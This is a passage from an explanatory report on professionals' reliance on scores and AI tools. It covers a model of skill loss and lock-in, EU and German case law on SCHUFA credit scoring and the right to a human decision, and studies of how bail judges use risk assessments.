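1. People copy a peer who works differently about half the time. The person therefore returns to AI at a rate of about 0.5 per week, which means lasting two weeks on average.
2. After *t* weeks of practice, the person's skill is 1 − e^(−0.2*t*), or 0.33 after two weeks.
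3. Some people last longer than others. Averaged over all the time such people spend working alone, skill is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, which equals ρ/(1 + ρ).
4. This is less than 0.6, so each person who leaves AI persuades fewer than one other to follow before going back. The attempt dies out.

Everyone could eventually produce work worth 1 instead of 0.6, and someone who kept practising would overtake the AI users after about 4.6 weeks. Few last that long. Lost skill is therefore a cost that people pay when they leave AI, not when they adopt it. With the same ρ, the outcome depends on *b*:

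| Value of AI-assisted work (*b*) | If everyone starts as an expert | If everyone starts reliant on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | They keep working alone | They return to working alone |
| 0.6 | They keep working alone | They stay with AI |
| 1.2 | They adopt AI | They stay with AI |

People could escape at *b* = 0.6 only if ρ exceeded 1.5. They would need to relearn almost four times as fast, or persist for about seven and a half weeks on average instead of two. The speed at which skills fade affects how easily a population becomes trapped, but it does not change the limits.

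In one set of simulations, Lambiotte let people occasionally choose at random and temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. When people reconsidered once a week, they went back to working alone after a 15-week boost but stayed with AI after a 17-week boost. When skills faded at half the speed, the boost had to last about 21 weeks for people to stay with AI.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the weeks only illustrate how it works. Lambiotte also assumed that people copy their peers without thinking ahead, and that a user's skill makes no difference to the value of AI-assisted work. The second assumption poorly describes a doctor who has to catch a tool's mistakes. When Lambiotte let skill improve AI-assisted work, the range of values that produced lock-in shrank, in one version from a width of 0.24 to 0.05.

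The accounting firm's experience illustrates how hard giving up software can be, but it doesn't test the rest of the model, because managers, not peers, decided when to adopt the software and when to drop it. The decision to drop it was painful for the accountants, but it also kept them from going back to the software before they had relearned the work.

### Auditors, analysts and fund managers

Recent evidence on auditors and accountants comes mostly from surveys, interviews and opinion. In a study commissioned by the Scottish accountants' institute, ICAS (2026), 72% of accounting professionals feared that generative AI could make errors or reach wrong decisions. In a Thomson Reuters survey (2026), 48% of professionals feared that AI was harming the development of independent judgement. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) cites a survey by the software company Caseware in which 88% of auditors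 thought AI tools risked undermining professional judgement. These surveys measure how common the worry is and do not test whether anyone's judgement has become worse.

For *AI Use in Auditing*, Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, half of them partners in audit firms. The interviewees described a cautious approach in which firms limit AI to narrow tasks, train junior staff and usually leave its use optional. It may be less optional than they suggested, since audit managers who don't use a tool have to explain why. Partners also have good reason to present their firms as careful, and the researchers did not test the auditors' skills.

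The experiments so far address other questions. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two that examined whether auditors become more open to AI-supported advice after writing about their strongest professional skills. These concern resistance to advice, which is nearly the opposite of over-reliance. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, propose two more relevant experiments. They predict that automating work with generative AI makes auditors less motivated and so worsens their judgement, which they plan to measure in a later audit task.

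None of these studies tested financial analysts or fund managers. Analysts would be fairly easy to test, because a firm could have them forecast profits without AI and then check the forecasts against the profits companies later report. Fund managers would be harder to test, because luck affects a year's returns so much.

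## The SCHUFA credit score and the right to a human decision

A lender's judgement is easier to check than a fund manager's, because borrowers either repay or they don't. Credit agencies use long records of repayment to produce scores that help lenders predict who will repay. The best-known agency in Germany is SCHUFA, a private company that supplies scores to banks, phone companies and shops. A lender turned down a woman with a poor SCHUFA record, and her complaint led the EU's highest court to rule that a score can itself count as a decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough.

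### From payment records to a refusal

A credit agency, like the designers of other risk tools, uses past records to decide how much weight to give each fact about a person. SCHUFA's latest score adds up points for twelve criteria, giving a total between 100 and 999. According to Expatica, a website for people living abroad, the criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account, the time spent at the current address and the number of enquiries in the past year about financial products such as bank accounts and credit cards. Having no payment defaults earns up to 264 points.

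A lender has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose that it earns €60 on a €1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses €600 on average if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected profit in euros is:

60(1 − *p*) − 600*p* = 60 − 660*p*

The loan is worth making only if *p* is below 60/660, or about 9%. The lender could program its software to refuse everyone above that threshold. Or it could ask a loan officer to consider the score alongside the applicant's income and savings, which would make the score a form of decision support. But if the loan officer still refuses everyone above the threshold, applicants get the same result as from the software.

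### A complaint that took five years

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts. According to its 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (case C-634/21), the woman asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers made the decisions.

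She complained to the regional data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

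SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU disagreed, for these reasons:

1. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. SCHUFA calculates the score automatically from personal data.
3. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected the applicant.

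The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the bank could not do so because it generally would not have the information. The CJEU therefore ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The National Law Review notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had already expressed serious doubts, because the law at the time regulated how companies used scores but not how agencies produced them.

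### Reliance as a legal test

After this ruling, whether SCHUFA makes a decision under Article 22 when it produces a credit score depends on how loan officers at other companies use that score. Producing the score is not a decision if they give it little weight, but it becomes one if they refuse nearly everyone with a low score, even if SCHUFA has changed neither the formula nor the data. Bankers' deference to scores therefore helps to determine what a credit agency may lawfully do.

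The test is strong reliance, which is broader than over-reliance. A loan officer draws strongly on a score when following it out of a considered view that it predicts better than personal judgement, and also when following it without thinking about applicants at all. It makes sense to protect applicants in both cases, because even a good score can rest on wrong data. But the test also gives banks an odd incentive to have staff depart from scores more often, since this could help keep the scores outside Article 22. The studies Meehl collected suggest that this would make lending decisions worse, unless the staff knew something relevant that the formula left out.

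The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's conclusion depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The CJEU took that finding from the Wiesbaden court and did not say what share of refusals would be enough. Another court might reach a different conclusion about a phone company or a bank whose staff regularly approve people with low scores.

A high refusal rate is also weak evidence that the score caused the refusals. Suppose a bank turns down 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have turned down 80 of them anyway because of low incomes or existing debts, the score changed the result for only 15. In the Spanish trial of family doctors, researchers could separate the tool's influence from the doctors' own mistakes because they hid its suggestions in some consultations. A refused applicant cannot find out what the bank would have done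 without the score.

### Proving what the bank did

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted to know the method SCHUFA had used to calculate their scores. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, SCHUFA had already given them tables showing their scores, the estimated probability that they would pay, and the types of data used and the associated default risk. A higher regional court in Dresden had largely sided with the claimants.

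The federal judges made refusals easier to challenge. The journalist Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, explains that applicants generally have to show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, adds that applicants do not need the bank's internal memos to connect the two.

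The presumption is a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, since the bank knows how it reached the decision and the applicant doesn't. However, it does not show how the loan officer used the score. An applicant whom the bank refused purely because of a low income could also benefit from the presumption if nobody produced evidence of the real reason.

SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now. The judges overturned the Dresden rulings and sent the cases back, because the Dresden court must first establish whether the claimants meet the conditions for a fuller explanation. If they do, the answers SCHUFA gave them in 2023 were not enough, and the court must decide what else they should receive.

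Hubrig regards the presumption as progress but objects that, under these rulings, people can demand details of the calculation only after they have lost a contract because of it. Someone planning to apply for a mortgage next year might reasonably want to find any error before applying. A German law that took effect a month later partly addresses this problem.

### What an explanation must contain

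Another case shows how little a refused applicant may learn. In Austria, a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

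In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough. The agency added nothing, yet the enforcement authority decided that the agency had complied. The woman went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court thought she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

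The CJEU confirmed that people have a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this duty. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

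For example, a shop might require 500 points and refuse an applicant who has 480. The agency could explain that two fewer credit card enquiries in the past year would have raised the score to 510. An applicant who never made those enquiries would then know what to dispute. But checking whether enquiries deserve so much weight would require comparing scores with repayments across thousands of borrowers. Researchers similarly had to count outcomes to find the sepsis model's failings.

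The CJEU linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, reasoning that people cannot use that right properly if they don't know why a company refused them. The loan officer who hears the complaint has the same difficulty if the bank has received only a score, and may be able to do little more than look at that score again.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that wants to protect them must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The CJEU held that this must happen case by case, so Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The company no longer makes the final decision on what is secret, but the procedure is slow, and the woman who won in 2019 was still in litigation over a €10 phone contract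 in 2025.

German courts had begun to apply the same idea before the October 2026 rulings. In April 2025, LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not excuse it from doing so.

### A new score and a new German law

SCHUFA launched its twelve-criterion score on 17 March 2026, having chosen the criteria from 250 candidates, according to BIIA (2026), an association of business information companies. SCHUFA describes the score as the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. A points table is easier to follow than the old system, which had separate scores for different industries.

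However, consumers and companies see the same number only if the company has switched to the new score. SCHUFA reports that about 25% of the companies that used its industry scores have done so, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expects about half of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to be using the new score by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain approval before switching. Until the change is complete, a person may see a good new score online and then receive a refusal based on an old one.

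Transparency does not make the results easy to accept. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv, 2026) examined cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some reported that their scores had fallen sharply when the system changed, although their behaviour had not visibly changed. People with falling scores are much more likely to seek advice than people with rising ones, so these cases can't show how common such drops were. They do show that a person's apparent creditworthiness can depend on which formula the agency uses.

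The law changed as well. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. Its text appears in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Companies may produce and use scores to decide on contracts, but not if the calculation includes:

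- sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin
- age, sex or name
- data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
- address data

Anyone who produces such scores must also tell people on request which of their data and criteria were used, how much weight the most influential criteria had, how meaningful the score is, and who received it. The section does not require a prior refusal, so the person planning a mortgage can ask in advance. Hubrig's objection is therefore weaker than it was, though it may become stronger again if an agency challenges the new duty. The Wiesbaden court suggested in its reference to the CJEU that if producing a score were not an automated decision, Germany would have no power to add its own rules about it. An agency might therefore argue that the duty covers only scores on which lenders draw strongly.

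Section 37a entitles people to contest a decision based on a score, present their point of view, and have a natural person decide. This wording is stronger than the GDPR's "human intervention", which could mean less than a fresh decision. But the section does not require the person deciding to know how the score works, have information beyond it, or be competent at assessing borrowers without it.

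Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, argued that the draft did not provide legal certainty and objected to its absolute ban on address data. The previous law had allowed agencies to use addresses as long as they were not the only data and the person had been told. It is unclear from the new wording whether "address data" includes how long someone has lived at an address, which Expatica lists among SCHUFA's twelve criteria.

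Article 22 may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The proposal listed the cases in which companies may make automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It also stated that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for an online lender to justify automatic refusals, since a human could nearly always have made the decision. Applicants would then depend more on the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, which the proposal kept. The EU AI Act adds separate duties of human oversight.

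### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to obtain them, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender cannot simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If it used a score from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score and the main factors that lowered it.

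These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision, so an American applicant does not have to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score, an issue that took German courts years to resolve. But neither act gives the applicant a right to have a human reconsider the refusal. A short list of reasons can also be a poor guide to a complex model, because the reasons listed may depend on the method used to rank the factors.

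### Whether a loan officer would do better

The European right to a human decision is most valuable if loan officers can spot good borrowers with poor scores, and there is some evidence that people can. In *Screening Peers Softly*, Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016) studied an American website where ordinary people lent money to one another. The interest rates that these lenders set predicted defaults 45% more accurately than the borrowers' exact credit scores. The lenders could not see those scores, but they could see a broad credit category, other financial information and whatever the borrowers wrote about themselves.

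This is encouraging, but it does not show that a single loan officer would beat a modern model. The rates combined the judgements of many lenders, and averaging cancels out some individual errors. The lenders also had financial data that were not in the score, and a better formula could have used those data too.

Human judgement can probably add most when a person's credit file contains few past loans or accounts. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that have historically had less access to credit. The main cause was the limited information in their files, not the design of the scoring models. They estimated that making scores equally precise would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates. This estimate relies on a model of the market, so it is less certain than the finding that the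 scores are less precise for these groups.

This can hurt people even when a score is well calibrated. In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 applicants, half with a 5% risk of default and half with a 25% risk. The lender uses the 9% threshold calculated earlier. In the first group, the files are detailed enough for the score to separate the two halves. In the second, the files are so thin that the score assigns everyone the group's average risk.

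| Group | Predicted risk | Loans approved | Low-risk applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed files | 5% or 25% | 500 | 0 |
| Thin files | 15% for everyone | 0 | 500 |

The score is right on average in both groups, and the lender applies the same rule to everyone. Yet the lender refuses 500 people in the second group who are as reliable as those it accepts in the first. Lowering the standard for the whole second group would lose money, because at a 15% risk the lender expects to lose €39 per loan.

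A loan officer could help by asking for evidence that the file lacks, such as a record of paying rent on time, but would have to be good at interpreting it. If a share *q* of the people the officer approves are truly low-risk, the default rate among everyone approved is 25% − 20% × *q*, which falls below the threshold only if *q* is at least 80%. An officer who picked at random would be right half the time and would lose the bank money. Even an officer who was right 70% of the time would lose money.

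The new German law may make this harder in one respect, because section 37a bars scores from using bank transactions. These show regular rent payments and a steady income, which could help people with little credit history. There are good reasons to keep such intimate data out of a score, but without it some reliable borrowers will depend on a loan officer who is willing to look beyond the score.

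Removing sensitive data does not remove bias either. According to the German consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says that it does not use age, origin, gender or names. But one of its criteria is the age of a person's oldest account, which puts young people and recent immigrants at a disadvantage. The criterion is still useful if long-standing customers are better risks, as they may well be. Lenders that want to correct for the disadvantage have to choose between measures of fairness that can conflict. Human discretion can also be biased, because a loan officer knows the applicant's name and age and hears their accent, which the formula ignores.

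Nobody knows whether years of relying on scores have made loan officers worse at this work. Studies have tested directly for skill loss in other professions, but no comparable study of loan officers seems to exist. A bank's records show when a borrower defaults, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Like the Finnish accountants, loan officers could therefore lose some of their skill without seeing errors that would alert them.

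A bank could test this fairly cheaply. Every year, it could give its staff a fresh set of past applications with the scores removed and ask them to predict who repaid. Because past files show outcomes only for people who received loans, the bank would also need to approve a few borderline applicants at random. In the invented example, lending to 100 people with a 15% risk would cost about €3,900 in expected losses, and the bank would learn whether its loan officers can tell the reliable borrowers in that group from the others.

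## Bail judges and risk scores

A judge who jails a defendant, like a bank that refuses a loan, does not find out what would have happened otherwise. This makes it hard for judges to learn from jailing people who could have been released, and hard for researchers to count these mistakes. American bail hearings have still produced some of the best evidence on how professionals use scores, because courts decide thousands of similar cases and often assign them to judges almost at random.

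At a bail hearing, soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. The defendant has not been convicted, so the judge is not supposed to punish them. The main questions are whether the defendant will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime.

### From an arrest record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) answers these questions in three steps:

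1. A court employee looks up nine facts in official records. Most concern the person's criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. The others include age and whether the current charge is for a violent offence, according to Wisconsin Law Journal's *Supporters, opponents argue racial preconceptions skew pretrial assessments* (2020). Race and sex do not count.
2. The employee converts these facts into points and the points into three scores. Two run from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. The third is a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.
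3. A second formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and how much misconduct it will tolerate, to produce a recommendation.

The formula is public, unlike COMPAS's. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), the developers estimated the weights from about 750,000 cases, and more than 40 counties have used the formula. The third step is a policy choice, so two counties could give the same person identical scores but opposite recommendations. The judge may ignore both the scores and the recommendation.

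### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a tool in a working court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but printed it for the judge only if the case number was even. In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family or ties to the area.

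The judge chose between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out of jail. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. Figures in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the same trial, show how the printout changed these choices:

| Cases | Cash bail without the PSA | Cash bail with the PSA |
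|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail | 149/344 (43%) | 173/335 (52%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond | 89/599 (15%) | 70/613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238/943 (25%) | 243/948 (26%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 70% of cases when the judge did not see them and 76% when the judge did. The recommendations made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

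To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind, because that person did not get a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

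Defendants who received cash bail may differ from those with the same score who received a signature bond in ways that the data do not show. For example, the judge may have noticed something that the score left out, such as a threat described in the police report. The cash bail group might therefore have behaved differently from the other group even if they had also received signature bonds.

Random assignment offers a way around this. The groups with and without the PSA should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, which is a correct decision that researchers can see, or cash bail, which is a mistake they cannot see. If the share of visible correct decisions is one percentage point higher in one group, the share of hidden mistakes in that group must be one point lower. Researchers can therefore tell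 whether the PSA changed the number of hidden mistakes, but not how many the judge made.

The counts for new crimes in the first analysis show how this works:

| Decision and outcome | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (visible mistake) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail (right or wrong) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

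With the PSA, visible mistakes were 1.1 percentage points lower. Correct signature bonds were 0.7 points higher, so unnecessary cash bail must have been 0.7 points lower. The total error rate was therefore a little under 2 points lower, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for differences between cases, and found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

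The PSA raised agreement by less than 6 points, so even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake, the error rate would have fallen by only about that much. The same judge also decided cases in both groups. After reading hundreds of printouts, the judge may have learned which facts count most in the PSA and given them more weight in the cases without printouts, which would have made the groups more alike.

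Following the PSA every time would probably have been worse than the judge's decisions. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, and Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one signature bond followed by a violent crime. Many people would consider the violent crime more than three times as bad, and with that weighting the data don't show which approach is better.

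These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) submitted the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, to the county in January 2024. The county did not wait for this report before ending randomization. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020.

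### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges who always had a risk score, whereas the Wisconsin trial compared one judge's decisions with and without one. Their 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. It covers 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city, which used its own tool instead of the PSA. The tool recommended jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crimes and release for everyone else.

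Judges released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing. The figures are very similar in Wisconsin, where the judge who saw the PSA rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree with its prediction but want to jail more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) would have occurred if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

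Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their outcomes were missing. The researchers estimated them as follows:

1. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so judges working similar shifts saw similar defendants. Yet some judges released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%.
2. Suppose that 13% of released defendants commit misconduct under judges who release 80%, and 14% under judges who release 90%. A straight line through these invented figures reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released everyone, including people whom many judges would jail.
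3. The researchers repeated this for defendants below each score threshold. The result estimates what would happen if the court released everyone below the threshold and nobody above it.
4. They compared each judge with the threshold that would release the same share of defendants.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimated that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

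The last figure is the least certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 97%. It also depends on a surprising estimate. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, but the straight line implies a rate of only 14.7% if the court had released everyone. For both to be true, the people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%:

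(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9)/0.17 ≈ 9%

That would mean the judges tended to jail the safer defendants, even though they jailed nearly half of those with the highest score. This is possible, but the line may also be slightly too low. If the true rate for everyone were 15.7%, one standard error higher, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of about 15%, close to the average.

The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possible outcome among the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without using the near-random assignment of cases, they could say only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

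The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that judges were pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates. The law in this city also allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

### What the better judges did differently

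The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information not included in the tool. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from court staff, for example that the defendant threatened someone's safety. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges attached more to demographic factors such as race.

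The worse judges also released fewer low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The release rate for these low-risk defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges did not react this way.

Luck does not explain all of the difference. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half, after the researchers allowed for chance. The better judges would still be hard to identify in advance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference.

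The conditions were poor for human judgement. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They rarely questioned the defendant. Judges with time to do so might do better, unless irrelevant details swayed them.

These results are compatible with the Wisconsin trial, in which the judge did better than the PSA, because the two studies involved different tools and judges and measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the PSA's recommendations as they stood, so its strict threshold counted against it, whereas Angelova and colleagues adjusted the threshold to match each judge. A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

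The results from the city, like other research on bail, fit the older studies that Meehl collected. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in which a machine-learning model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These gains depend on judges following the model, which they often don't do, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that real tools have had modest effects at most.

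### Advice as protection from blame

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even when it gives the judge no new information. Albright tested this in Kentucky, where a checklist (again not the PSA) scored each defendant from 0 to 24. Court officers phoned judges and could tell them whether the score was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the checklist stayed the same.

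Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the rate for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the increase might therefore have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. Albright separated the two effects by looking at defendants on either side of a boundary:

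1. At the boundary between moderate and high risk, defendants with 13 points were more likely to avoid money bail than those with 14. The gap was 6.5 points before the law and 12.7 after it, an increase of 6.2.
2. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the recommendation was the same on both sides. Any change there should come from judges paying more attention to the risk level. The gap grew only from 7.9 points to 9.9, which suggests that judges had already used the level in about 80% of cases.
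3. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright attributed between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. Only 16% of defendants just above the boundary avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 30–40%.

The estimate is less precise than this range suggests, because the data cover less than three months before the law. A simpler check supports the estimate. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points, from 66%, in cases with a minor charge and no risk factors, where judges did not need a risk level to see that the defendant was low risk.

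Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If they release someone who then commits a crime, they can point out that they followed the official advice. In an invented example, a judge expects 10 units of blame if a defendant released without money bail commits misconduct. Unnecessarily jailing someone costs the judge 1 unit, and money bail leads to jail half the time. Albright assumes that judges receive no blame if a defendant who paid money bail commits misconduct. If *p* is the probability of misconduct, the expected costs are:

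- 10*p* for release without money bail
- 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail

The judge therefore releases the defendant if *p* is below 5%. If the recommendation reduces the blame from 10 units to 6, the threshold rises to 0.5/6, or about 8%, and the judge releases more people without changing any prediction about them.

The data fit this account but do not prove it, because Albright had no measure of blame. Judges may instead have felt that they should follow a recommendation made by the state legislature. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

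Evidence from elections gives the explanation some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. However, judges may want to look tough before an election whatever the tool recommends. A better test would be whether they also become more likely to follow advice to release defendants before an election.

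### A tool that lost influence in Virginia

Virginia used risk scores for sentencing, after conviction. The state abolished parole in 1994 and expected violent offenders to spend longer in prison. To make room for them, it adopted a tool that identified nonviolent offenders who could safely receive a punishment other than prison, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

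In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined how sentences for serious crimes changed when judges received risk scores. People with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. In the working-paper version, they also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

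The judges' discretion explains much of this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges' departures from the advice were related to a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race, and that Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences. In a simulation, following the advice strictly would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Some departures may still have been justified, because a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was. A bail judge has fewer legitimate reasons to ignore a risk score.

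### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. They point to the frequent overrides, the lack of effect in the Wisconsin trial and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. The judges differ from the doctors who followed planted errors, perhaps because bail tools use a few familiar facts, so judges feel able to disagree. A doctor may suspect that software has detected something in a scan that a person would miss.

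A judge can reject a fifth of a tool's recommendations and still rely on it too much, because the rejected advice may be good and some of the accepted advice bad. The Wisconsin trial provides a better test, because it shows what the same judge did without the advice. If the judge had relied too heavily on the PSA, mistakes should have been more common in cases where the judge saw the printout, and they were not. Ben-Michael and colleagues separately examined cases in which the PSA recommended cash bail. Seeing the recommendation made no significant difference to how often the judge correctly rejected it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it involved only one court.

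Albright's result is harder to reconcile with the reassuring view. Kentucky judges changed their decisions because of a recommendation based on risk levels that most of them already knew. If they did so to avoid blame, they might follow a bad recommendation just as readily. But even after the law took effect, they required money bail for roughly half of the people recommended for release without it. Albright did not test whether the decisions became better or worse. The study therefore shows that official advice influences judges, but not that they rely on it too much.

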